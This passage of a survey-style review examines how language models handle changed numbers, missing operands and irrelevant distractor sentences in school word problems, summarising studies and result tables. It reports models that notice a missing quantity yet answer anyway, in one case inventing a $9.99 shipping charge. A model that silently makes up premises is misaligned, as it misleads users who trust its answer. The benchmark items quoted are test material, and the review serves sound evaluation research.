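| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58* |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66* |

Długosz and colleagues report that four of the eight drops are no longer significant once number size is accounted for. The odds ratios suggest a more modest effect. Number load explains a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral, but for Gemma-2b the ratio moves only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the drop loses significance mainly because the evidence for it was already weak. For Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B, number load explains practically nothing. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that number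 load is a crude measure, because it leaves out fractions, carries and the way a model's tokenizer splits a number. Harder numbers therefore explain some of the decline in some models, and the rest remains unexplained.

### Binding errors or arithmetic errors?

On one variant of the toy problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct made both an arithmetic error and a binding error. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then computed 158 − 238 = −80 instead of subtracting 158 from the total of 238. Its conclusion was that the problem must contain an error.

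Długosz and colleagues changed the solved examples in the prompt to find out which kind of failure dominates in each of the eight models. One version rewords the solutions. In another, each solution lists every given quantity with its meaning, restates what to find, and then calculates. In two other versions, the model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it, so the model still has to assign each number to its role but no longer does the arithmetic.

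Phi-2 gives the clearest result. With the simpler of the two program formats, its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. The drop remained under both worded formats. Phi-2 could evidently set up many calculations that it couldn't carry out, which suggests arithmetic was its main weakness.

Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2b is less accurate on the variants because its variable binding, their term for operand binding, is fragile. The drop from the original problems was significant with reworded solutions and disappeared when the prompt made the model list the quantities first. But the gap closed mostly because accuracy on the originals fell from 21% to 12%, while accuracy on the variants rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%. If listing the quantities had repaired the binding, accuracy on the originals should not have fallen. The evidence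 also comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model that solves about one problem in five.

Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral lost accuracy on the variants only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers didn't explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for these two models other than learned patterns, though they can't rule out sensitivity to formatting. Llama-3-8B had trouble with the new worded formats themselves. It often gave no answer, and its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded solutions and 16% with the listed quantities. The researchers compare this to a person failing at two tasks at once. They present all these explanations as hypotheses and suggest testing them with activation patching.

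### Small changes with a fixed structure

An obvious remedy for the number-size problem is to keep the new numbers small. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, set out to do this with a pipeline that needs no handwritten templates:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters), translates a problem into a formula with named variables. The pipeline continues only if the original numbers, put into the formula, give the original answer.
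2. The model lists which numbers may change and under what conditions, such as staying whole or positive.
3. It proposes new values, and a program calculates the new answer from the formula.
4. The model lists the exact phrases that have to change, and a program replaces them and leaves the rest of the text alone.
5. A final automatic audit discards variants with leftover old values, malformed text or a mismatched answer.

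In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version changes the values to 30 friends and "a fifth as many", so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36.

The team ran the pipeline on problems that GPT-OSS had already solved, from GSM8K and from two collections of shorter and more regular problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. The audited sets contain 732 GSM8K variants, 1,597 from MAWPS and 570 from MultiArith. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems got through, against more than 93% for the other two. Longer stories often mention a quantity more than once, and every mention has to change. GPT-OSS and two other open models then answered the variants, with these percentages correct:

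| Model | GSM8K variants | MAWPS variants | MultiArith variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

On the short problems, changing the numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. Barker and colleagues report drops of 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 points on GSM8K, but they measure each drop from 100%, and only GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. Of the 2,000 original GSM8K problems in the study, Gemma4 had solved 1,627 and GPT-OSS 1,885, so Gemma4 must have solved between 80% and 86% of the problems that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 retained problems were typical of those, Gemma4's real drop was about 6 to 12 points, less than half the reported 25.8, and DeepSeek-R1's was 1 to 7 points by the same reasoning. The real drops were larger if the retained problems were easier than average, which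 they may have been.

Even for GPT-OSS, starting from 100% exaggerates the drop, because a set of only solved problems can't show any gains. In the worked example above, the same selection would keep the 450 solved originals and show a loss of 30, or 6.7%, although the overall fall was 3.6 points. GPT-OSS solved 94.3% of the GSM8K originals. If new numbers made no difference, it should score at least that well on variants of the problems it had solved, because those problems are more likely to suit it. It scored 87.8%, so luck in the selection can account for at most 5.7 of the 12.2 points, or just under half.

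Some of the remaining 6.4 points could come from faulty variants. Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks, and they warn that these may have missed some inconsistent problems and that some answers counted as failures may have been cut off or unreadable. Such faults are most likely in GSM8K, where the pipeline had the most trouble.

The study's design addresses the objection about number size, and the published examples keep the numbers small. In one, 17 and 14 carrots with 24 good ones become 18 and 15 with 20 good ones. But Barker and colleagues don't compare the sizes of the old and new numbers across the whole set. Size is also not the only source of difficulty, since taking a fifth of a number is harder than taking half. Calculating the number load of every original and variant would settle the question of size. Running all three models on the 732 originals as well, and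 counting how many answers each model changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, would allow a paired test of the drops in accuracy.

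## Do models notice that an operand is missing?

A language model should work backwards to fill the blank in 52 − __ = 35, but it should leave the blank unfilled in 52 − __ = ?, where the result is also unknown. On school word problems, most recent open models fill the first kind of blank almost as well as they solve ordinary problems. They leave the second kind unfilled much less reliably, and many give an answer even after writing in their working that something seems to be missing.

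### Working backwards to a recoverable number

In 2023 even the best models had trouble filling in missing numbers that could be worked out from the rest of the problem and its answer. *Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) took problems from GSM8K and two simpler collections, replaced one number in each with a blank and supplied the original answer. With eight solved examples and a chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original GSM8K problems but correctly filled in only 38.6% of the blanks. GPT-3.5 fell from 58.4% to 10.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 37.0% to 6.8%. The gap was also large on the simpler MultiArith problems, where GPT-3.5 solved 97.0% of the originals but correctly filled in only 14.5% of the blanks.

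Much of the difficulty came from how the problem was written. Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 first rewrite each problem so that *x* replaced the blank, the known answer became a statement and the value of *x* became the question. The apple problem would become "A shop has 52 apples, sells *x* and has 35 left. Find *x*." This raised accuracy from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith and from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 could evidently do many of these calculations but didn't set them up when the problem had a blank.

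A newer test does this rewriting in advance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, hide a number, add the original answer to the text, and have Gemini 3 Flash turn the result into a natural problem that asks for the hidden number. They keep the new problem only if Gemini can solve it. Of 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 15 did worse on the reversed GSM8K problems and five did better, with an average drop of 3.0 points. The four weakest models, which solved fewer than 60% of the originals, lost 9 to 15 points, and none of the other 16 lost more than 5.1.

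The comparison with 2023 makes the newer models look somewhat better than they are, since they never had to do the rewriting themselves. Gemini's check also removed reversed problems that Gemini got wrong, which probably made the remaining set easier.

Some models answered a reversed problem with the original answer, as if they had filled the blank in 52 − __ = 35 with 35. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answer, but they may have copied it from the reversed problem, which contains the 35. Replacing the numbers before reversing the problem would help to distinguish these explanations, because the memorised answer would no longer appear in the text.

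Working backwards can also check a model's original answer, as in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023). If a model answers 52 − 17 with 35, the method hides the 17, supplies the 35 and has the model solve for the hidden number several times. The more often the model returns exactly 17, the more likely it is that 35 was right. This should catch occasional errors, but it can miss a consistent misreading. A model that adds instead of subtracting gets 69, and if it makes the same mistake when working backwards, it will recover 17 from 52 + __ = 69.

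In *ClozeMath*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) hide the equations in worked solutions, such as "48/2 = 24" in "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May", and train a model to restore them from the question and the surrounding words. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 74.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 71.6% after ordinary training on the same solutions. Hiding random stretches of text instead gave 71.2%, so it mattered that the blanks were equations. All the training questions are complete, so the training includes no blanks that the model should leave empty.

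### What models do when the number is gone

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested missing numbers that can't be recovered from the rest of the question. They took GSM8K questions with two or three numerical conditions and deleted one at random. Human checkers discarded any question that still had a solution, which left 582. GPT-4o judged the responses, counting one as abstaining if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

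The team compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows ten of the twelve models.

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8 |
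| Phi-3-medium | 216 | 210 | 47.8 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 449 | 762 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

When a number was missing, the chat models wrote slightly less than usual, while the reasoning models wrote 1.7 to 4.4 times their usual amount. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking and that chat models are much more robust. The claim about reasoning models fits DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini better than o1, which abstained more often than any chat model in the table. The chat models weren't very robust either, since they failed to abstain on about half of the questions.

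How often models notice a gap depends heavily on the kind of gap. In another set, Fan and colleagues paired stories with the wrong questions, so that a story about cookies ended by asking how many pencils someone has. All five chat models abstained on at least 92% of these, and even DeepSeek-R1 did so on 84.3%. A question about pencils that appear nowhere in the story is hard to overlook, whereas a story with one number deleted still reads like an ordinary school problem.

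One experiment supports the idea that models learn to answer at length through training. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Afterwards it wrote longer responses, especially to questions with a missing number, and abstained less often. This is better evidence than the comparison between model types, because the only difference between the two versions of the model is the training on those 50 responses.

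### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each paragraph of the reasoning models' working for doubts about whether the question had a solution. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubts in 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second of about 54 paragraphs, but it abstained in only 16.5% of them.

DeepSeek-R1 used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing, compared with about four times when the question was complete. Its responses were also longer when a number was missing, but it still used these words about four times as often per paragraph. Without this difference, a high rate of doubt would be little evidence that the model noticed the missing number, since it might doubt every question.

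Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition problems that had been made unanswerable. They instructed the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. One problem was to find how much a buyer saves by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement. In its working, the model listed three payments of $29.98 and "a one-time shipping and handling charge of $9.99", which does not appear in the question, and it gave 6 as its final answer. The test is built from published problems, so the model may have partly recalled a charge from the original.

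Other responses never reached an answer. On the manually checked test questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 16.9%, made up the missing information on 27.8%, and kept going until it ran out of tokens on 55.3%. When Liu and colleagues interrupted such endless responses and demanded an answer, the models could say "I don't know" in more than half of cases.

They also asked the interrupted models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and mostly got correct explanations. This is weaker evidence that the models had already noticed the problem, because the request told them that the question was unanswerable. By the end of the working, linear probes could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with over 80% accuracy in most of the models. As with the missing minus sign, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

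Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. A language model judged whether the working explicitly recognised that information was missing, and whether the final answer abstained. In a manual audit of 200 abstentions, every one had detected the gap first, so the rates multiply:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{detect}).$$

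For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1, this gives 45.3% × 41.1% = 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, it gives 52.9% × 40.0% ≈ 21%. Both models usually answered even when they had recognised the gap.

In the same figures, the 14-billion-parameter model more often missed the gap (54.7% of questions) than detected it and answered anyway (26.7%), so about two thirds of its unjustified answers came when it had not detected the gap. Gu and colleagues' detection rates are much lower than the rates of doubt in Fan and colleagues' study, probably because recognising a gap is a stricter criterion than expressing doubt, and because Gu and colleagues' questions also covered history, science and medicine.

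Telling a model that it may abstain can make it do so much more often. Tong and colleagues score five kinds of response, from 0 for silently inventing a value to 100 for asking for it, with 25 for stating an assumption and 50 for abstaining. A Qwen3-8B model that they had trained only on answerable problems averaged 8.84 on a set of unanswerable school problems, so it can have left the missing value unfilled in at most 18% of its responses. When the prompt added that it should reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so on 74% of the problems. The model could evidently detect that many of these problems had no answer, but it rarely abstained without that instruction. The obvious next check is how often the same instruction makes it refuse complete problems.

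### Training models to leave the gap open

Gu and colleagues train models to judge whether a question can be answered before solving it. The model first lists what the question gives, checks whether that is enough, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". After "UNANSWERABLE" it must stop and abstain. The model learns the format from 1,091 examples and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that keep to the format, are consistent with their verdict and get the right result. A response that refuses a complete question loses a point.

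The table compares this method with the untrained model and with a prompt to check for missing information first. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Detected gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | none | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| | prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| | judge first | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | none | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
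| | prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| | judge first | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap, as the format requires. For Qwen3, the prompt alone produced the same detection rate and most of the gain in abstention, with a similar drawback. The smaller model benefited much more from training. Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

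Whether the cost is acceptable depends on how often people leave something out. If a fraction *q* of questions lack necessary information, and an unjustified answer is as bad as a lost correct one, training the smaller model pays off when

$$69.9\,q > 5.0\,(1-q),$$

which means when *q* is above about 7%. The threshold for Qwen3 is about the same. It would be lower in medicine, where Gu and colleagues argue that an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal.

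Liu and colleagues run their probe while the model works, and when the probe indicates that a question is unanswerable, they insert an instruction to stop and say "I don't know". This requires no retraining. It raised abstention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point. The instruction accounted for most of this gain. Cutting the working short without it made all three models in that comparison invent more answers, so long responses can't be the whole problem.

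Tong and colleagues trained models with their graded rewards, which also give credit for asking for the missing information and for conditional answers. They made about 30% of the training questions unanswerable and compared their rewards with two alternatives. One rewarded only correct answers to complete questions, and the other also rewarded "I don't know". They tested the models on their own benchmark of 274 unanswerable problems, which they kept out of training.

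| Model | Training reward | Score on unanswerable problems | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85 |
| | also "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 |
| | also asking and conditional answers | 51.73 | 91.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | correct answers only | 5.29 | 94.84 |
| | also "I don't know" | 49.43 | 89.72 |
| | also asking and conditional answers | 57.20 | 90.60 |

Rewarding only correct answers lowered the two models' scores, which were 22.81 and 29.20 before this training. The richer reward produced the best scores and reduced accuracy on GSM8K less than rewarding "I don't know" did. But a model that refused every question would score 50, so its score of 51.73 is modest for a method meant to teach something better than refusal. The models learned to abstain early in training, while asking and conditional answers increased more slowly.

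In shorter runs with Qwen3-8B, raising the share of unanswerable questions in the training data from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28.28 to 53.19 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.49% to 82.10%.

GPT-5, without any of this training, scored 20.07, less than a model would get by openly stating an assumption every time. GPT-5 also judged the responses, though human labels matched about 98% of its verdicts on a sample of its own responses. GPT-5 is from 2025, so its score doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 handle missing numbers.

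### Is a stated assumption a mistake?

People often leave things out, and an assistant that asked about every omission would be tiresome. One of Tong and colleagues' problems shows how reasonable an assumption can be. In the original version, Olivia attempts all ten problems in a contest, gains 5 points for each correct answer, loses 2 for each wrong one, and scores 29. The task is to find how many she got right, which is seven. In the altered version she still gains and loses points, but both values are left out.

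A model could answer "assuming 5 points for a correct answer and a 2-point penalty, she got seven right". Those values are plausible for a school contest and fit the total of 29, but 12 points and a 1-point penalty also give 29, with three correct answers. Stating the assumption lets a reader correct it, since the answer "seven" alone gives no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

This is a reason to separate stated assumptions from numbers the model makes up without saying so, as Tong and colleagues do. An abstention rate hides the difference, because both count as failures to abstain. The distinction matters less in the $9.99 example, because the prompt had ruled out any assumptions.

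Conditional answers expose a sharper disagreement. If a correct answer earns *g* points and a wrong one costs *p*, Olivia got

$$c = \frac{29 + 10p}{g + p}$$

problems right. Tong and colleagues would reward this formula twice as much as a refusal. Gu and colleagues instruct their training judge to count a "formula with variables" as a failure to abstain, so it would earn nothing for the task. A model trained to do well on one measure could therefore do badly on the other with the same response.

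The formula is the more careful answer, but "seven, if it's 5 points and a 2-point penalty" is probably more useful to someone helping a child with homework. The best response might give both. Tong and colleagues' scheme assigns each response a single label, so it has no separate category for responses that do. A program that reads only the final number also misses any assumption the response states, however clearly.

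## Do models use numbers that do not belong to the calculation?

Language models released up to 2024 often used numbers that didn't belong to the calculation. When researchers added one irrelevant statement with a number to school word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and one smaller model lost more than 65 percentage points. A re-test in March 2026 suggests that much of this loss came from added statements that weren't clearly irrelevant. When the statements were clearly irrelevant, even the 2024 version of GPT-4o lost at most two points. In other tests, smaller open models still lose a lot of accuracy, especially when a problem contains several extra numbers.

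### What makes an extra number tempting

In the apple problem, the distractor "9 of the remaining apples are small" is easy to mistake for part of the calculation. The 9 has the right unit, apples, and refers to the shop's own stock. The wording also suggests subtraction, because in a school problem "9 of the remaining apples" could easily continue with "are rotten" or "go to a neighbour". If a model subtracts the 9 small apples, it answers 26 instead of 35.

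Other distractors share only some of these features. DistractMath-BN, the Bangla test set that accompanies *DAGGER*, has three types of distractor. The table shows how each would look in the apple problem.

| Type | Added sentence | What invites its use | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related entity | The bakery next door has 9 apples. | same unit | different owner |
| Orthogonal attribute | Each apple weighs 9 ounces. | same apples | a weight is not a count |
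| Null-effect event | The shop wanted to throw away 9 apples but kept them. | same unit, same owner, a verb of removal | the stock did not change |

Error rates were highest with related entities, ranging from 46% to 94% depending on the kind of model, compared with 24% to 81% for attributes and 27% to 86% for events. These rates include problems that the models would have got wrong anyway. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) also found lower average accuracy on its mathematics task with similar distractors (79.7%) than with dissimilar ones (87.8%).

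An extra step (26) and a misplaced number (52 − 9 = 43) may have different internal causes, because *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* finds that a model determines operations and operands in different layers.

### From GSM-IC to the kiwi problem

GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), the 2023 test set that is the source of the "in range" rule for distractor numbers, adds an irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K. Accuracy fell sharply on the altered problems. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information.

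In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp from their GSM-Symbolic templates. "No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

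Every model in the study scored lower than it did on the original GSM8K questions. Phi-3-mini lost the most, 65.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o lost 32.0 and o1-preview 17.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that more recent models declined more than older ones, but the older ones started with lower scores. Mistral-7b-v0.1 fell from 44.5% to 16.2% and Phi-3-medium from 87.3% to 29.4%. Phi-3-medium lost about twice as many points, yet both models lost about two thirds of their correct answers, compared with about one third for GPT-4o.

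The team then changed the eight solved examples in the prompt. In one version, all eight were distractor-free variants of the question the model had to answer. Phi-3-medium rose from 29.4% to 30.2% and Llama3-8b-instruct from 18.6% to 19.6%. In another version, the examples were different questions that contained distractors, with solutions that ignored them. Phi-3-medium fell to 22.6% and Llama3-8b-instruct scored 19.2%.

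Two weaker models reacted very differently to examples of the same question. Gemma2b rose from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral-7b-v0.1 from 16.2% to 62.5%, far more than either scored on ordinary problems without distractors. They most likely copied the steps of the examples and filled in the new numbers. Imitating a familiar solution closely therefore works well against distractors, at least when the right solution is in the prompt. This complicates the claim that models get distracted because they imitate solutions.

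### The re-test of March 2026

Apple, whose researchers wrote both tests, released the GSM-Symbolic data but not the GSM-NoOp problems. Anyone who wants to repeat GSM-NoOp has to write new distractors, so later versions differ from the original and from one another.

An independent team did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and for the GPT-4o snapshot that was current when the original study appeared. The team took ten variants of each of the 100 templates and had Opus 4.6 add a distractor to each variant, with the three published GSM-NoOp problems as a guide. After the team removed malformed results, 945 questions remained. The prompt included the usual eight solved examples and asked for a chain of thought, and the team used a program to score the last number in each response.

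On these questions, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in the original study. The team then had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant, although the team had told Opus 4.6 to avoid ambiguous ones. On those 117 questions, the three models lost between zero and two points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. Opus 4.6 also audited the distractors and accepted 36% as truly irrelevant, but the losses on those questions were no clearer.

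GPT-4o was the same model as in 2024, so better training can't explain why its drop disappeared. The selection of distractors must be responsible.

However, the audit removed two kinds of sentence. The first kind changed the correct answer. For example, one stated that referees had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, so a model was right to use it. The second kind gave outdated numbers, such as an item's sale price last month or a bag's weight last season. These were good distractors, because they are tempting but a careful reader can dismiss them. The accepted sentences are less tempting. One mentions a discount for orders of 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller order, and another states that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls.

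The auditors were themselves language models, so they may have rejected the sentences that language models tend to misread. The filter would then have removed the hard distractors along with the faulty ones, and the remaining questions would almost inevitably be easy. The two auditors also agreed only weakly (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.32), so "truly irrelevant" is not a well-defined label. Human readers could sort the 828 rejected sentences into those that change the answer and those that only appear to. The models' accuracy on the second group would show how distractible they are.

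The sample is also small, at 117 questions. For a model that is right about 95% of the time, the margin of error would be about four points in either direction if the questions were independent. It is wider because variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. The re-test can rule out a 30-point loss on these sentences, but not a five-point loss.

### More distractors and longer solutions

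Adding a single sentence doesn't show how the damage grows with the number of distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a test set called GSM-DC in which a program controls that number. The program starts from a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as there are Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of Meat Markets. The program then adds a distractor, the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which is the sum of the other three numbers. It is calculated from quantities in the solution but isn't needed to find the answer.

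This construction guarantees that a distractor can't change the answer, a clear advantage over sentences written by a person or a model. The drawback is that the problems are unusual. All arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, so 4 × 4 counts as 1, and a random guess is right one time in five.

The team tested six models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, on problems with two to five solution steps and 1 to 15 distractors. The prompts contained five solved examples and background information about the relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

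These figures measure step accuracy, which requires every equation in the working to be right, so they don't mean that GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the problems incorrectly. Yang and colleagues describe step accuracy as stricter than a second measure, under which any solution with an unnecessary quantity fails. A model that worked out the number of Seafood Supermarkets and then ignored it would fail, even if its final answer was correct. Accuracy on the final answer also declined but stayed higher.

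The damage was greater in longer solutions. Yang and colleagues summarise this with a power law for the error rate,

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta},$$

where *m* is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta they give δ ≈ 0.11 with two steps and δ ≈ 0.49 with five. The second value doesn't match the step accuracies above. It would multiply the error rate by 15<sup>0.49</sup> ≈ 3.8 between one and fifteen distractors, but Grok's errors rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The claim that distractors hurt more in longer solutions may well hold, but these exponents are poor evidence for it.

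Other tests show less sensitivity to the number of distractors. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-14B solved 92.5% of the mathematics problems with one distractor and 91.0% with fifty. Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B showed no noticeable drop with up to twenty distractors but lost about 11 points with fifty. Llama3.1-8B lost 10 points with five distractors and 30.5 with fifty. The contrast with GSM-DC may come partly from GSM-DC's strict scoring and partly from its distractors, which are tied by formulas to the quantities in the solution.

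Handwritten distractors lower accuracy even when there are far fewer of them. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *BanglaMATH*, added one to four to each of 60 Bangla school problems. With two, accuracy dropped by about 20% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the strongest of the five models in their main test. This estimate is rough because 20% of 60 problems is only 12.

### Does longer reasoning help?

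DistractMath-BN can be used to compare ordinary models with reasoning models. Its 3,685 problems come from the Bangla versions of two collections of school math problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and contain an average of 2.7 distractors each. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker checked that each distractor left the answer unchanged. The ordinary models saw five solved examples and wrote a chain of thought, while the two Qwen3 models could reason for up to 7,168 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

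| Model | MGSM | MGSM with distractors | MSVAMP | MSVAMP with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4 | 23.2 | 53.9 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2 | 22.2 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.8 | 26.3 | 60.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

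The ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points, and the reasoning models lost 14 to 20. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least, 3.2 points on MGSM, where it had solved only about a quarter of the problems to begin with.

Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length, generated about 3,100 tokens per problem on average, roughly five times as many as Gemma-3-12B. Distractors made Qwen3's responses longer, from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens on MGSM, much as a missing number lengthens the responses of other reasoning models. It is unclear how much the extra tokens helped, because Qwen3 and Gemma-3 differ in far more than the length of their reasoning. Comparing Qwen3 with and without its long reasoning would be more informative.

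*DAGGER* proposes a method that uses fewer tokens. The model writes a graph of the calculation and labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor, and a program does the arithmetic. After training on 3,000 example graphs and then on 3,000 questions with known answers, Gemma-3-12B scored 64.0% and 66.8% on the two sets with distractors, close to Qwen3-8B. It used about 360 tokens per problem. None of the training problems had added distractors.

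The labels themselves seem to help. When the team left them out of the example graphs, a 12-billion-parameter model at the first stage of training scored 60.4% instead of 65.4% on the MSVAMP problems with distractors. On the original problems, the difference was only 0.6 points. Having to decide explicitly whether a number matters evidently helps a model make somewhat better use of what it has read.

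### Is it the number or the extra sentence?

A distractor adds text as well as a number, and the text alone might confuse a model. To separate the two effects, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences with and without numbers into GSM8K problems. They tested 13 models and added up to twice as many sentences as the original problem had. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

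| Model | Original | One sentence, no number | One sentence, with number | Twice the original sentences, no numbers | Twice the original sentences, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.0 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 66.3 | 48.3 |
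| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 |

Added sentences with numbers lowered scores more than sentences without them in every case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost nearly 10 points when one sentence with a number was added, but its score barely changed when the sentence had no number. The two smallest effects were in the large commercial models. Sentences without numbers also lowered some models' scores substantially, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 lost 17 points to them.

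The comparison would be cleaner if the sentences differed only in whether they contained numbers. One published illustration contrasts "He keeps running to exercise" with "He runs 60 meters each sprint", but in the test itself, the sentences without numbers came from a list of 20 general facts, while those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems. The GSM8K sentences sound like part of a word problem, which may be enough to make a model use them. They can also change the problem by accident. If the added sentence were "She gives 3 of them to her brother", "she" and "them" would refer to a person and objects already in the problem, and the correct answer might change. The procedure has no step to catch such changes.

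o3's response to one of these problems shows what a mild form of distraction looks like. The question was how many unmanned ruined castles there are in Scotland, and the added sentences concerned a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. The model correctly found 44 castles. It then worked out that the payment plan came to $3,350 and that there were four guns. It kept the three calculations apart, so the extra numbers never entered the answer about castles. A scoring program that read only the last number would still have recorded a 4.

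### Surface patterns or a reasonable assumption?

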